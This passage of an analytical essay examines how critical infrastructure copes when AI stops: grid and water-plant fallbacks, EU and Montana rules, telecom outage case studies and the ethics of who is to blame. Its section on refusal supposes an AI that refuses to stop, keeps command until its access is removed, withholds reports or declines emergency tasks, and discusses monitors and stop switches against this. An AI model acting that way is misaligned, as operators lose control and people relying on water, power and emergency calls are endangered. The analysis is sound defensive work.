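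Stewart and colleagues report that many smaller utilities have moved quickly to cloud services because regulators watch them less closely. These utilities also tend to buy finished products and lack the bargaining power to have a supplier change one. The utilities most exposed to a supplier's failure may therefore also have the fewest engineers.

The control-room rules may also loosen. In 2026 a US national laboratory began testing AI tools with Amazon for decisions such as where to cut power during a wildfire, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The tests run in a research control room connected to Amazon's cloud, and the laboratory says it wants to support human oversight. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that in July 2026 the US energy department announced funding for several grid projects, including one on AI agents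 for local distribution networks.

Hendrik Hamann, a scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told the same event that operators analyse only a few of the billions of situations a grid might face, and that AI could check far more. That would probably make the grid safer while the AI is running. But operators who can check thousands of cases can also run lines closer to their limits. If the AI then stops, checking only a few cases would be less safe than it was before, because the lines would have smaller safety margins. Operators would have to reduce the flows on those lines before they could safely return to the old method.

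### Where AI gives commands

Stewart and colleagues say the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous grid control, but they describe one working example. Entergy Louisiana uses AI and smart-meter data to predict which local transformers are about to fail. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages and 48,000 minutes without power, about 90 minutes per outage, partly by rerouting power automatically.

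It isn't clear how much of this the AI does. When it predicts that a transformer will fail, it is only advising the crew that replaces it. Rerouting power means controlling equipment directly, but utilities have long had switches that do this without machine learning. If the AI stopped, the protective relays would still cut off a faulty line, and crews would replace transformers after they failed instead of before. Customers would have more outages, though probably no large ones. The report doesn't describe a test in which the AI was stopped.

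AI can also lead to deliberate power cuts. Some utilities in California and similar regions use models to look for signs of fire near power lines, and a warning can lead to the line being switched off. Switching it off makes the line safe but is not safe for someone whose ventilator depends on it, so a false alarm could do more harm than the model shutting down.

Some AI affects the grid from outside the control room. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes software that automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings. In RAND's model of a very cold week in Europe, this software more than doubled the grid's energy reserves. If it stopped everywhere at once during such a week, ordinary thermostats would probably keep the buildings warm, but the grid would lose the extra reserves when it most needed them.

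RAND's researchers also ran thousands of simulations of a grid with several operators. As more operators got AI, the whole grid's performance began to decline because those without it struggled to respond to the others' unexpected moves. Simulations are only modest evidence about real control rooms, but an outage that disabled AI for only some operators could create the same mixture within minutes.

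### Water plants and hospitals

K-water, South Korea's state-owned water company, says AI runs its Hwaseong treatment plant autonomously, including setting the chemical doses. That is more automation than at Richmond, where operators set some doses by hand. K-water's account is promotional, so it can't show how well the staff would manage without the AI.

In general, a plant whose dosing model stops has two fallbacks. A simple controller can keep the dose in proportion to the flow, which works until the river gets dirtier. An operator can also do a *jar test*, stirring several samples of river water with different doses to see which clears best. The test takes most of an hour and needs someone who can judge the result. The rules requiring manual operation and stored water at unattended plants would cover this kind of stoppage in any state that has adopted them.

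In hospitals, AI mostly reads scans, writes notes and warns of patients who may be getting worse. The colonoscopy software in the Polish and Norwegian studies is typical. Doctors could still do the examination with it off, and the only concern was how many growths they would miss.

Automated insulin pumps do give commands. Tandem's Control-IQ, for example, predicts a patient's blood sugar from a sensor under the skin and changes the flow of insulin every few minutes. If the readings stop for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to a rate the patient and doctor programmed. The algorithm is fairly simple, and most users wear the pump at home, but its fallback is a good model. The simpler mode is in the same device, needs no network, and is used often because sensors often lose their signal.

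### What nine agencies advise

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance on AI. NSA (2025), one of the three American agencies, summarised it as advising owners to use AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

The guidance advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, both for safety and because some AI systems are too slow for processes with strict timing. It also warns that when AI directly influences control, a problem can grow before operators notice it. The advice is firmer for language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Utility Dive describes the guidance as ensuring that AI can never take dangerous actions without human oversight, which is a stronger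 claim than the guidance's recommendation to limit AI's control.

Owners should set thresholds at which the plant defaults to non-AI systems, and their safety and emergency procedures should include ways to bypass or replace the AI. They should also record a known good state of the plant, so that staff can tell when to restore from a backup. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills that a bypass requires.

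The threshold is hard to choose because real faults are rare. Suppose an AI controller goes wrong in one hour out of 1,000, and a monitor catches 95% of the bad hours but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the good ones. In 1,000 hours it will raise about 0.95 true alarms and 10 false ones, so more than nine in ten switches to the fallback will be unnecessary. The agencies recommend making this comparison but don't say what to do about the result. A waterworks with full tanks could treat the false alarms as practice. An operator of a process that is hard to switch over would be tempted to raise the threshold, and would then catch fewer real faults.

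The guidance is voluntary by its own terms and doesn't specify how quickly a bypass must work. It may have the least effect where it is most needed, since, as Utility Dive points out, many water utilities have tiny security budgets and no dedicated security staff.

### Europe's stop button

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces that part of the EU's AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, says that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse its output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

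Article 14's requirement to halt safely applies to the AI system, not the plant around it. The article doesn't define "safe state", and a supplier could reasonably argue that a dosing model has reached one when it stops sending instructions and leaves the pump at its last setting. That wouldn't guarantee the town clean water six hours later. Article 15 mentions backup plans only as one way a supplier may make its system robust. Article 26 requires the organisation using the AI to appoint competent people to oversee it, but those people may not be able to run the plant.

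A utility could comply fully with Article 14 and still have nobody who can do the AI's job. European utilities' duties to keep their services going come from other laws, such as the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which requires operators that a government has designated as critical to plan for continuity and recovery.

Only high-risk systems need the stop function. For critical infrastructure, that means AI used as a *safety component* in running road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises draft Commission guidelines that would limit this to AI that directly protects people or equipment from physical harm and is used by a designated critical entity.

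| Counts as high-risk in the draft | Does not count |
|---|---|
| AI that senses pressure in a water monitoring system | Forecasting electricity demand, where separate systems handle safety |
| AI that looks for anomalies in grid stability or shutdown procedures | Predicting maintenance on gas pipelines, where separate safety systems still work |
| AI that guards the perimeter of electricity sites | Monitoring a grid's networks for cyberattacks |

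The draft therefore leaves out most of the AI that ERCOT describes, even if a European operator used it. It could also leave out a system that a utility has come to depend on, if the supplier sells it as a way to save energy or chemicals.

The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) may close part of that gap. Under them, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience is not a safety component, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is. A chemical-dosing model would seem to count as a safety component under the second test. But the draft guidelines predate the amendments, and a recital in the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as unnecessary for the infrastructure to function. Read literally, the recital would exclude the AI whose loss matters most. Regulators or courts will have to settle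 which reading applies.

The same amendments delayed the duties for infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs its AI in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may never have to add a stop function under this law.

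### What Montana took out

Montana came close to requiring both a stop function and a fallback. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced, applied to anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure, and had three parts:

- The user had to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time".
- Before a full shutdown, the user had to consider what disruption it might cause.
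- The user had to have a plan for running the facility without the AI, review it every year and test it.

Article 14 does not impose the last of these. That duty would have applied whatever the reason for the stoppage, and the test it required would have shown whether anyone could still do the work.

The enacted law kept none of the three. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised standard. The user writes this policy after the AI is already in place, and a plan made under federal rules can take its place. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as the removal of a shutdown requirement. Dropping the tested fallback plan was at least as important, because a utility that can run without its AI will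 usually find a way to switch it off.

The Montana bill's main purpose was to protect people's right to own and use computers, with infrastructure as an exception. The bill gave the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as an example of a compelling government interest, but that exception has since shrunk. In Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions*, the example is now that such a facility develops a risk management policy.

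In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and to consider whether doing so would disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it. SB 53, which California passed in its place in 2025, mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector and did not expect rules to keep pace with adoption. In New York, an audit of utilities cited risk in a "growing dependency" on AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

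### When a provider goes down

Large AI services have already failed for millions of people at a time. On 10 June 2025, a routine operating system update on OpenAI's servers cut many of their processors off from the network. ChatGPT gave errors or slow answers for more than ten hours, and at the worst point about a third of requests failed. Businesses that used OpenAI's models in their own products also had trouble that day.

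On 18 November 2025, a fault at another company made ChatGPT and its competitor Claude unreachable for many users, along with thousands of other sites. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had changed the permissions on a database. The change doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors, which crashed the software that read it. Most traffic was moving again after about three hours.

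The users mostly waited or did the work themselves. People can start writing an email without help immediately, and most office work can wait at least a day. These outages are therefore poor evidence that losing an AI service is harmless. They do show that one mistake can cut off all of a model's users at once, and that restoring service can take hours, far longer than a plant could run without its next set point.

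The November outage also weakens the case for relying on a second supplier as the only backup. Someone who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude could still lose both, despite their separate models and data centres, because the traffic went through the same third company. This is the shared-cause failure that the beta factor measures. A utility with two AI suppliers would have to trace both connections to the plant before treating them as independent.

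### Handing over in a failure, a shutdown and a refusal

Control engineers use a standard method called *bumpless transfer* to switch a valve or pump from automatic to manual control. Suppose an AI system is running a dosing pump at 40% of its maximum speed, and the manual setting is still at 25% from the last time anyone used it. Switching to manual would suddenly cut the dose by more than a third. With bumpless transfer, the manual setting follows the automatic one while the pump is in automatic, so the pump stays at 40% after the switch until the operator changes it.

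Bumpless transfer works well if the AI's settings were right until it stopped. If the AI had been drifting, the operator inherits a bad setting that looks normal. The operator then needs the known good state that the nine agencies recommend recording, and a way to check the water without the AI.

How much help the AI can give with the handover depends on why it stopped:

| | Sudden failure | Ordered shutdown | Refusal |
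|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff take over while the AI still works? | No | Yes, if the order allows time | Only if it continues with its other tasks |
| How do they learn the state of the plant? | Instruments and saved records | The AI's account, checked against instruments | Instruments, since the AI may not report |
| Who can still send commands? | Usually nobody, though old settings may stay in force | The utility decides in advance | The AI, until staff remove its access |
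| Would a spare copy of the model help? | Often | Not if the order covers the model | Probably not |

An ordered shutdown is the easiest kind for a single plant to manage, but perhaps the hardest for a country. European regulators can order an AI system withdrawn, and one central office holds that power over systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models. If an order took effect everywhere at once, utilities would all need the same engineers at the same time. Staggered dates would let those engineers help several utilities in turn, but regulators could stagger them only if the system were safe enough to leave running for a few more weeks.

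### Which safeguards cover a refusal

The nine agencies' table of AI risks covers bad data, drift, attacks and invented answers, but not refusal. Article 14 doesn't mention refusal either. Several of the safeguards would still work if an AI refused, because they don't depend on why it stopped.

Bypass plans and manual controls are the clearest examples of safeguards that would still work if the AI refused to stop. Article 14's stop function should also work, as long as it acts from outside the model by cutting its power, network link or permissions. A typed request to the same model gives no protection against refusal. The agencies recommend identifying the AI separately from human users in the plant's logs. If the AI also has its own account, staff can disable that account without locking themselves out during an emergency.

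It is safer still not to give the AI access in the first place. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. With this design, the AI could withhold its advice but couldn't keep control of the plant.

Thresholds catch only some refusals. A monitor can easily detect that no set point has arrived for five minutes, but it is less likely to detect that the AI is skipping one task in ten, especially if all the numbers it does produce are good. Owners could have the plant check that each instruction was carried out and send any that wasn't to a person after a fixed time.

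A partial refusal is also the most likely kind, and it can happen without any attempt to bargain. AI companies train models to decline requests that look dangerous, and emergency work on a power grid can look dangerous. An engineer who asks how to disable a protective relay may use the same words as an intruder. ERCOT suggests that language models could one day recommend load shedding in an emergency. A model might decline to choose whose power to cut when operators most need an answer. The automatic relays would still work, but control room staff would have to plan the slower cuts themselves. They would need a list of which districts to cut first and recent practice in using it.

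## When does the loss of human fallback make a stoppage lethal?

A stoppage endangers people when neither a crew nor the normal automatic system can get the service running within the buffer time:

Danger if buffer time < takeover time and buffer time < restoration time

A utility that loses its human fallback has a very long takeover time, or an endless one if nobody can do the work at all. That doesn't always matter. If the automatic service returns within the buffer, nobody needed the crew. If even a skilled crew would have been too slow, as at Richmond's water plant, where the tanks overflowed within three minutes, losing the crew changes nothing. The loss makes a survivable stoppage dangerous only when:

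Takeover time with a crew < buffer time < restoration time

Ukraine's power companies probably depended on human fallback in December 2015. Their crews restored power by hand within about six hours, while repairs to the remote controls took months. Without those crews, customers could have waited a long time for power in winter.

The crew also has to keep the service going until the automatic system returns, which may mean working in shifts for weeks. People don't all reach danger at the same moment. Suppose 1,000 people use ventilators at home, with battery lives spread evenly between two and ten hours. If power returns after four hours, 250 batteries will have run out, and each further hour without power adds another 125.

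### How long people can wait

The buffer depends on what has stopped and what people have in reserve.

| What people rely on | What stops | Typical buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Home ventilator battery | Mains electricity | A little over 4 hours for the patient who died in Portugal |
| Mobile phone mast | Mains electricity | Often a few hours; California requires 72 hours in areas at high risk of wildfire |
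| Water towers and reservoirs | Water treatment | About a day; less than 12 hours in Richmond in 2025 |
| Hospital generator fuel | Mains electricity | 37 hours for a 10,000-litre tank at 1,000 kilowatts |
| Dialysis | Treatment sessions | 2 to 3 days, the usual gap between sessions |

These buffers can shorten one another. If a phone mast's battery lasts three hours and a patient's ventilator battery lasts four, the patient has to call for help within three hours, before the phone stops working. A dialysis patient may be able to wait two days for treatment, but not if the power fails on the morning of an appointment.

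### Forty water plants at once

The numbers in this example are invented. Forty water plants stop at the same moment because they all depend on the same AI system. Each has 24 hours of stored water. A crew needs 12 hours to restart a plant by hand, and the AI won't return for several days. Ignoring travel:

Plants saved = crews × (24 / 12)

This assumes that a crew can leave once its plant is running. A crew that has to stay to operate its plant can save only that plant.

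| Crews | Plants saved if crews can move on | Plants saved if crews must stay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |

If all forty plants fail together, at least 30 will run dry before the five crews can restart them. An inspector who tested the plants one at a time could still pass all forty, because the crews could restart any single plant with 12 hours of water to spare.

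The result is also sensitive to travel time. With an hour's drive between plants, a crew finishes its second restart after 25 hours, an hour too late, so 20 crews save only 20 plants. If customers halve their consumption, the water lasts 48 hours and each crew has time to restart three plants, even with the driving. Ten crews then save 30 plants instead of 10. A prompt appeal to save water can therefore help as much as adding many engineers.

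A water plant can run dry without killing everyone it serves. But if thirty cities needed tankers, as Richmond did, all on the same day, most would get few or none.

### When the neighbours have stopped too

Most emergency plans for a single failure rely on help from somewhere nearby that is still operating. Utilities lend each other crews, and hospitals divert ambulances to nearby hospitals. Spain restarted its grid partly with power from France.

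Australia has been debating such help for mobile phones. After repeated failures of calls to Triple Zero, the national emergency number, a Senate inquiry recommended mandatory roaming, which would let customers use a rival's network when their own is down. Telstra, one of the three big operators, opposes this and warns that customers of a failed rival could overload its network, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands*. Telstra has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its concern is plausible. If two equal networks each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other would have to carry 120%. Emergency calls are a tiny part of that traffic, so a network that gave them priority could probably carry them all.

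Many rural areas have only one mobile provider, the National Farmers' Federation told the inquiry (Crosby, 2026, *Senate report demands Triple Zero overhaul*). Callers there have no second network to fall back on. Between July 2024 and October 2025, the telecoms ombudsman received at least 35 complaints from rural people who couldn't reach Triple Zero. Some walked or drove long distances to find a signal and others drove straight to hospital, so they still had a fallback, though a slow one.

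An AI supplier's failure could put cities in the same position as those rural areas. If two networks relied on the same AI system, its failure would stop both, even if they had separate masts and engineers. Spare equipment doesn't protect against this kind of shared-cause failure.

### How a fallback disappears

Utilities rarely decide to abolish their fallback. It tends to go in stages, and each stage looks sensible at the time.

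Utilities usually cut spare staff first, because the automation works well. Suppose a standby crew costs $1 million a year and the plant needs it once in 50 years on average. Each use then costs $50 million. A manager who cuts the crew and moves on after five years has about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) of leaving before the plant needs it. At this stage the utility can still rehire the staff within weeks or months.

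The operators who once ran the plant by hand eventually retire. New people can learn the work as long as somebody is left to teach them, but each year there are fewer teachers. This loss can begin before the automation arrives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "anticipatory disinvestment" in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that when firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train for it, and the shortage of trained people then becomes a reason to bring in the AI. They base this argument on incentives and don't measure the effect.

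Telstra's nationwide outage of 8 July 2026 gives some idea of what a loss of expertise looks like from outside. It disrupted transport, payments and emergency calls. Emergency calls depended on the system that keeps the network's clocks in step. External investigators found that nobody clearly owned this system and that Telstra had too little technical expertise to manage it, according to *Telstra outage highlights why reliability must be uplifted* (2026), by the consumer body ACCAN. ACCAN doesn't say whether Telstra once had that expertise and lost it.

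Utilities also remove the old controls, often during a refurbishment, because handwheels, paper diagrams and copper wires cost money to maintain and are not needed on an ordinary day. After that, trained staff alone cannot restore manual operation, and the utility has to buy and install equipment again.

In the last stage, suppliers have stopped making the old parts, the training courses have closed, and engineers have redesigned the service around what only the automation can do. Rebuilding the human fallback then takes years. In the example of the forty plants, suppose that five crews remain and that each can train one new crew a year while doing its own job. The region then needs two years to reach the twenty crews that could save every plant. If no crew remains, it has to start from old manuals, which may not have been kept.

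### Telecare alarms on copper lines

Two inquiries by regulators and independent reviewers, one in Britain and one in Australia, show how people can lose a fallback without noticing. Neither case involved AI.

Telecare alarms let frail people call for help by pressing a button, often on a pendant. In Britain these alarms have traditionally called a monitoring centre through the home's landline. A copper landline carries electricity from the telephone exchange, so a simple phone works even when the house has no power. A digital landline runs through a router that needs mains electricity or a battery.

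British phone companies are replacing the copper network because it is past its intended lifespan and increasingly unreliable, according to Ofcom (2025), the UK's communications regulator. Ofcom's *Investigation into Virgin Media’s compliance with rules relating to vulnerable consumers* (2023) found that Virgin Media mishandled the switch between August 2022 and December 2023. The company didn't properly identify which customers had telecare alarms, and it disconnected customers it knew had alarms if they didn't respond to its messages about the change. Those customers' alarms couldn't reach the monitoring centres until the company reconnected them.

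Ofcom concluded that this put thousands of people at direct risk of harm. The BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'* reports that neither Ofcom nor Virgin Media has given an exact number or said how long people were at risk. ISPreview, a trade site, mentions earlier reports that two vulnerable Virgin Media phone customers had died, but Ofcom's published summary doesn't attribute any death to the disconnections.

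The human fallback still existed in a sense, because the monitoring centres had staff ready to send help. But people can take over only once somebody notices that they need to, and a person who falls and presses a dead button may lie on the floor until a visitor comes. The button looks the same whether or not the line works, so the fault is hidden, as it is in a shutdown valve whose spring has snapped.

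The disconnections also show a weakness in relying on advance notice. Virgin Media had contacted these customers and cut off those who didn't answer. People who are ill, deaf or confused are probably less likely to answer and more likely to need the alarm. The company stopped moving customers in December 2023 and later contacted 42,991 telecare users to help them through the change. It now keeps trying to reach people who don't respond instead of disconnecting them.

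### Optus, September 2025

Just after midnight on 18 September 2025, engineers working for Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, took a piece of equipment out of service before a firewall upgrade without first diverting its traffic. The network soon rerouted ordinary calls, but it failed to reroute most emergency calls from South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales.

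During an Optus outage, people made 605 attempts to call Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, and only 150 connected, according to a CommsDay account reproduced by TelSoc, an Australian telecoms society. Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, but Optus later said police had told it that only two were linked, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Even those two people might have died if the calls had connected.

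Optus could have ended the failure within minutes at any point that night. It needed only to tell its contractor, Nokia, to put the equipment back into service. It had the people, the controls and the skill, and lacked only the knowledge that something was wrong:

| Time on 18 September | Event |
|---|---|
| Just after midnight | Engineers lock the gateway, and the first alert follows within minutes |
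| From 10:13 | Five customers report over four hours that they can't reach Triple Zero |
| 13:31 | South Australia's ambulance service alerts Optus |
| 13:51 | Optus declares a major incident |
| 14:20 | Optus tells Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returns within minutes |

It took more than 13 of the outage's roughly 14 hours to notice the failure. Nokia's staff assumed the first alert was a side effect of the planned work. Optus tracked emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a failure in a few regions. Telstra, whose operators answer every Triple Zero call, saw nothing unusual either, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. The failed calls never reached those operators. The five customers described the problem correctly, but the call-centre staff, following a script that asked about immediate danger, didn't pass the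 reports on.

After the repair, Optus told the communications department that the failure might have affected up to ten calls, according to the DITRDCSA statement to the Senate. The department learned the true scale a day later.

As an automatic backup, a phone that can't reach its own network in an emergency should connect through any other network in range, which engineers call camping on. Of the 605 attempts, 84 got through by another route within Optus, and only 66 of the remaining 521 (13%) reached another network.

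Part of the explanation is that the backup took longer to take over than callers were likely to wait. Camping on to another network can take 40 to 60 seconds, during which the caller hears nothing, and Schott thought few people in an emergency would wait that long, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*. Some phones also spent time searching for an older 3G network that no longer existed. Optus had also cut the timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying, from 600 seconds to 10, to solve a different problem with emergency calls on one model of phone.

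Schott blamed a lack of care and discipline. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), an engineer's blog post, objects that Schott's review lists ten mistakes without explaining why each had seemed reasonable. For example, the engineer doing the work had correctly followed a procedure that three reviewers had checked, and another engineer had isolated the equipment as a precaution. The criticism seems fair, because fifteen earlier firewall upgrades had gone well, which would have made most people less suspicious of an alert during the sixteenth. Telling staff to take more care wouldn't change that, but regional monitoring would.

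### Does any stoppage kill?

There is a good case that once the human fallback has gone, any AI stoppage will kill people. Every buffer is finite, so if nobody can take over, harm can be avoided only by restoring the AI in time. Restoring it may require people who understand the plant, as well as electricity, telephones and fuel, which could have stopped for the same reason. A service with millions of users will also always include a few whose buffer is close to zero.

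The Optus figures give a rough sense of how quickly those few add up. Two linked deaths among 455 failed attempts is about one for every 230. At that rate, a death becomes more likely than not after about 160 failed calls:

1 − (1 − 1/230)^160 ≈ 0.5

Optus was losing about 32 calls an hour on average, so it would have reached that point in about five hours. The estimate rests on only two deaths, and some people must have called more than once, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. But it suggests that a stoppage that is safe for almost every user can still be likely to kill someone.

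As a claim about any AI stoppage, though, it is false. Much of the AI now in grid control rooms only forecasts or advises, and losing it for a day cuts nobody off. Even where an AI does vital work, there are several ways for people to survive without a crew:

- **The buffer may be long.** A water plant with a day of storage can wait out a ten-hour failure like ChatGPT's in June 2025. It couldn't wait out a supplier's bankruptcy.
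- A simple automatic backup may be enough. An insulin pump that loses its sensor goes back to a programmed rate, and load-shedding relays work without any AI. Camping on was also a simple backup, however, and it rescued only about one call in eight that needed it. Owners have to test a backup under the conditions in which they expect to use it.
- A second AI may take over, provided that it doesn't share the first one's model, network connection or supplier. It also needs its own access to the controls.
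- Notice gives people time to prepare, if the warning reaches them and they can act on it.

Without human fallback, stopping a vital service is dangerous unless something else restores it before the shortest buffers run out. A permanent stoppage would kill people if nobody could replace the AI or the service. Known outages of AI services have lasted hours, but a stoppage caused by a government order or a refusal could last much longer.

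### Dependence beyond a single plant

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. That need weakens as AI replaces workers. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose out to firms that don't. Each institution's decline also makes the others harder to correct. For example, a state that supports people who have lost their jobs gains power over them while depending less on their taxes.

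In the extreme case Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy stops maintaining the infrastructure that people need to survive, because serving AI systems pays better. This is almost the opposite of a stoppage, since the machines keep working, but for somebody else. The loss of human fallback makes both dangers worse, because people who can't run the waterworks themselves can't credibly threaten to switch off the system that does. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

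The argument that market pressure leads firms to give up human fallback applies only partly to utilities. A city waterworks has no competitor that will take its customers if it keeps an extra crew, so it faces less market pressure than is assumed for firms in general. Regulators can also require manual controls, as some American states do. Tight budgets may still lead utilities to lose their human fallback, though more slowly.

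Views also differ on what small failures do to a society that is becoming dependent on automation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which minor disruptions gradually weaken resilience until one critical event sets off a catastrophe. But small failures can also serve as warnings. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A frightening stoppage would be such an interruption and might persuade a government to rebuild its human fallback while it still could.

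Outages in Australia led to an inquiry and proposals for enforceable standards, but they didn't prevent further failures. After Optus had a major outage in November 2023, its parent company's subsidiaries paid more than $12 million in penalties over emergency calls, according to the communications regulator, ACMA (2026). The September 2025 failure followed less than two years after that outage. Crosby lists three more in 2026, at Vodafone, Telstra and Optus.

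### Proving the fallback first

Some writers on AI safety propose that operators should have to prove, before an AI takes over, that people can run the system without it, and keep proving this afterwards. In one version, an institution has to show that it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with its present staff. Staff would know in advance when to switch the AI off and who may do so. After a stoppage, the AI would return first as an adviser, while people kept control.

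The proposed fallback test would show whether people can run a plant without the AI. The rules for unattended water plants are similar, but the Great Lakes board's six-month trial tests whether a plant can run without people.

A fixed 72-hour test of manual operation would be arbitrary. It is too short if the AI's supplier needs two weeks to repair it, and it doesn't show whether staff can take over in time. A better test would measure how long staff take to notice an unannounced stop and take over, and compare that with the shortest time any user can safely go without the service. Staff would then have to keep the service running manually for as long as restoration might realistically take.

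Even that would test only one plant. For the forty in the example, a regulator would also have to count the region's crews and check that no two plants relied on the same people. If crews had to stay and worked 12-hour shifts, forty plants would need eighty crews. Few regions would pay for that, and it would probably be cheaper to build more storage or make sure the plants didn't all use the same AI.

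The test would also cost money and carry some risk, and it could delay an AI system that would have saved lives. This objection is reasonable if the old controls stay in place, because the operator can start using the AI and run the test later, but it is much weaker if the operator is about to remove those controls.

Australia's 3G shutdown shows that a warning can prompt a delay without uncovering the faults that make a shutdown dangerous. In August 2024 a Senate committee judged the dangers of closing the network too early, including those to public safety, "too great to ignore", and asked Telstra and Optus to postpone, according to the Parliament of Australia. The companies extended the deadline to 28 October 2024. Later failures revealed that an estimated 1.7 million Samsung phones were set to make emergency calls only through a 3G network that had closed, according to iTnews' *Labor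 orders comprehensive review of triple zero legislation*. Testing every common phone with 3G switched off might have found these phones while the old network could still carry their calls.

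## Who is responsible for deaths if the fallback was removed?

The utility that removed its human fallback is usually the most responsible for the deaths. But whoever stopped the AI may also be to blame, and sometimes the supplier or the regulator is too.

In a hypothetical case, a water utility serving 200,000 homes dismisses its 30 plant operators and lets an AI system run the plant. The system works well for five years, then stops. The tanks hold 24 hours of water and nobody left at the utility can run the plant by hand, so the taps are dry for a week. Ten people die, some of them dialysis patients whose clinics have no water. All ten would have lived if the utility had kept its operators, who could have restarted the plant in 12 hours.

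Something can cause a death without being to blame for it, as when a storm kills people. Whether anyone must pay compensation is a separate legal question, and a court may decide that nobody must, even when the blame seems clear.

### Whoever stopped the AI

Whether the AI refused to work or people switched it off, the case against whoever made that decision is that the customers had water until the stop, and ten of them died because of it. If the decision-maker knew that nobody could take over, they can't plead ignorance.

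The main objection is that stopping work isn't killing. Most people think killing is harder to justify than letting someone die. In *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, Persson and Savulescu (2005) give the example of a driver on the way to save two people, who may leave one dying person by the roadside but may not run somebody over to get there in time.

A stoppage doesn't clearly count as either causing deaths or allowing them. The online essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* retells the philosopher Philippa Foot's example of an actor who stays at home on the night of the performance. It is unclear whether she ruined the play or only allowed it to be ruined.

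Jeff McMahan proposed a test for such cases in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993). It applies when somebody takes away protection that was keeping a person alive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, whoever takes it away merely lets the person die if both of these are true:

- They provided the protection themselves.
- The protection still needs something from them, or has not yet begun to work.

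Removing a safeguard can count as killing the person it would have saved. In one of McMahan's examples, a firefighter sets up a net under someone who has jumped from a burning building, and the victim's enemy pulls it away. The enemy kills the victim, because the net belonged to somebody else and would have worked without further help.

By this test, an AI that refuses to continue lets people die, because it is withdrawing its own work, which the plant needs every few minutes. A utility that switches off its own AI also lets people die. An intruder who disables the AI kills them, because the intruder removes protection that someone else provided. A regulator that orders the AI off against the utility's wishes seems to kill them too, even if it is trying to prevent something worse.

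Persson and Savulescu object that McMahan's test relies on a moral judgement it was supposed to avoid. McMahan says a machine's support still needs something from its provider if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider, and "properly" already implies that the provider may take them back. Under Persson and Savulescu's own test, you let something happen if it would have happened had you made no decision. If the AI had been out of action that day, the water would have stopped anyway, so an AI that refuses still only lets people die. But people who switch off a working AI change what would otherwise have happened, so they cause the deaths.

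Persson and Savulescu deny that killing is in itself harder to justify than letting someone die, so they don't conclude that those people acted worse than the AI. They find it absurd that someone could be free never to supply aid but forbidden to withdraw it. This argument is weaker for the water utility, which would still have had its operators if it had never installed the AI. Its customers are therefore worse off than if they had never had the AI's help.

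People who switch off an AI may also have a good reason. If an intruder had taken it over and was poisoning the water, leaving it on might have killed far more than ten people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosophers Barry and Øverland, who classify removing protection as enabling harm, a category between doing harm and merely allowing it. In their view, people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. This seems about right for a shutdown, which needs a serious reason. Whoever orders one should first find out who can take over.

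### Can an AI be to blame?

An AI can cause deaths without being to blame for them. Persson and Savulescu point out that earthquakes and predators kill, though neither is a moral agent. Someone is normally to blame only if they understood what they were doing and could have responded to the reasons against it.

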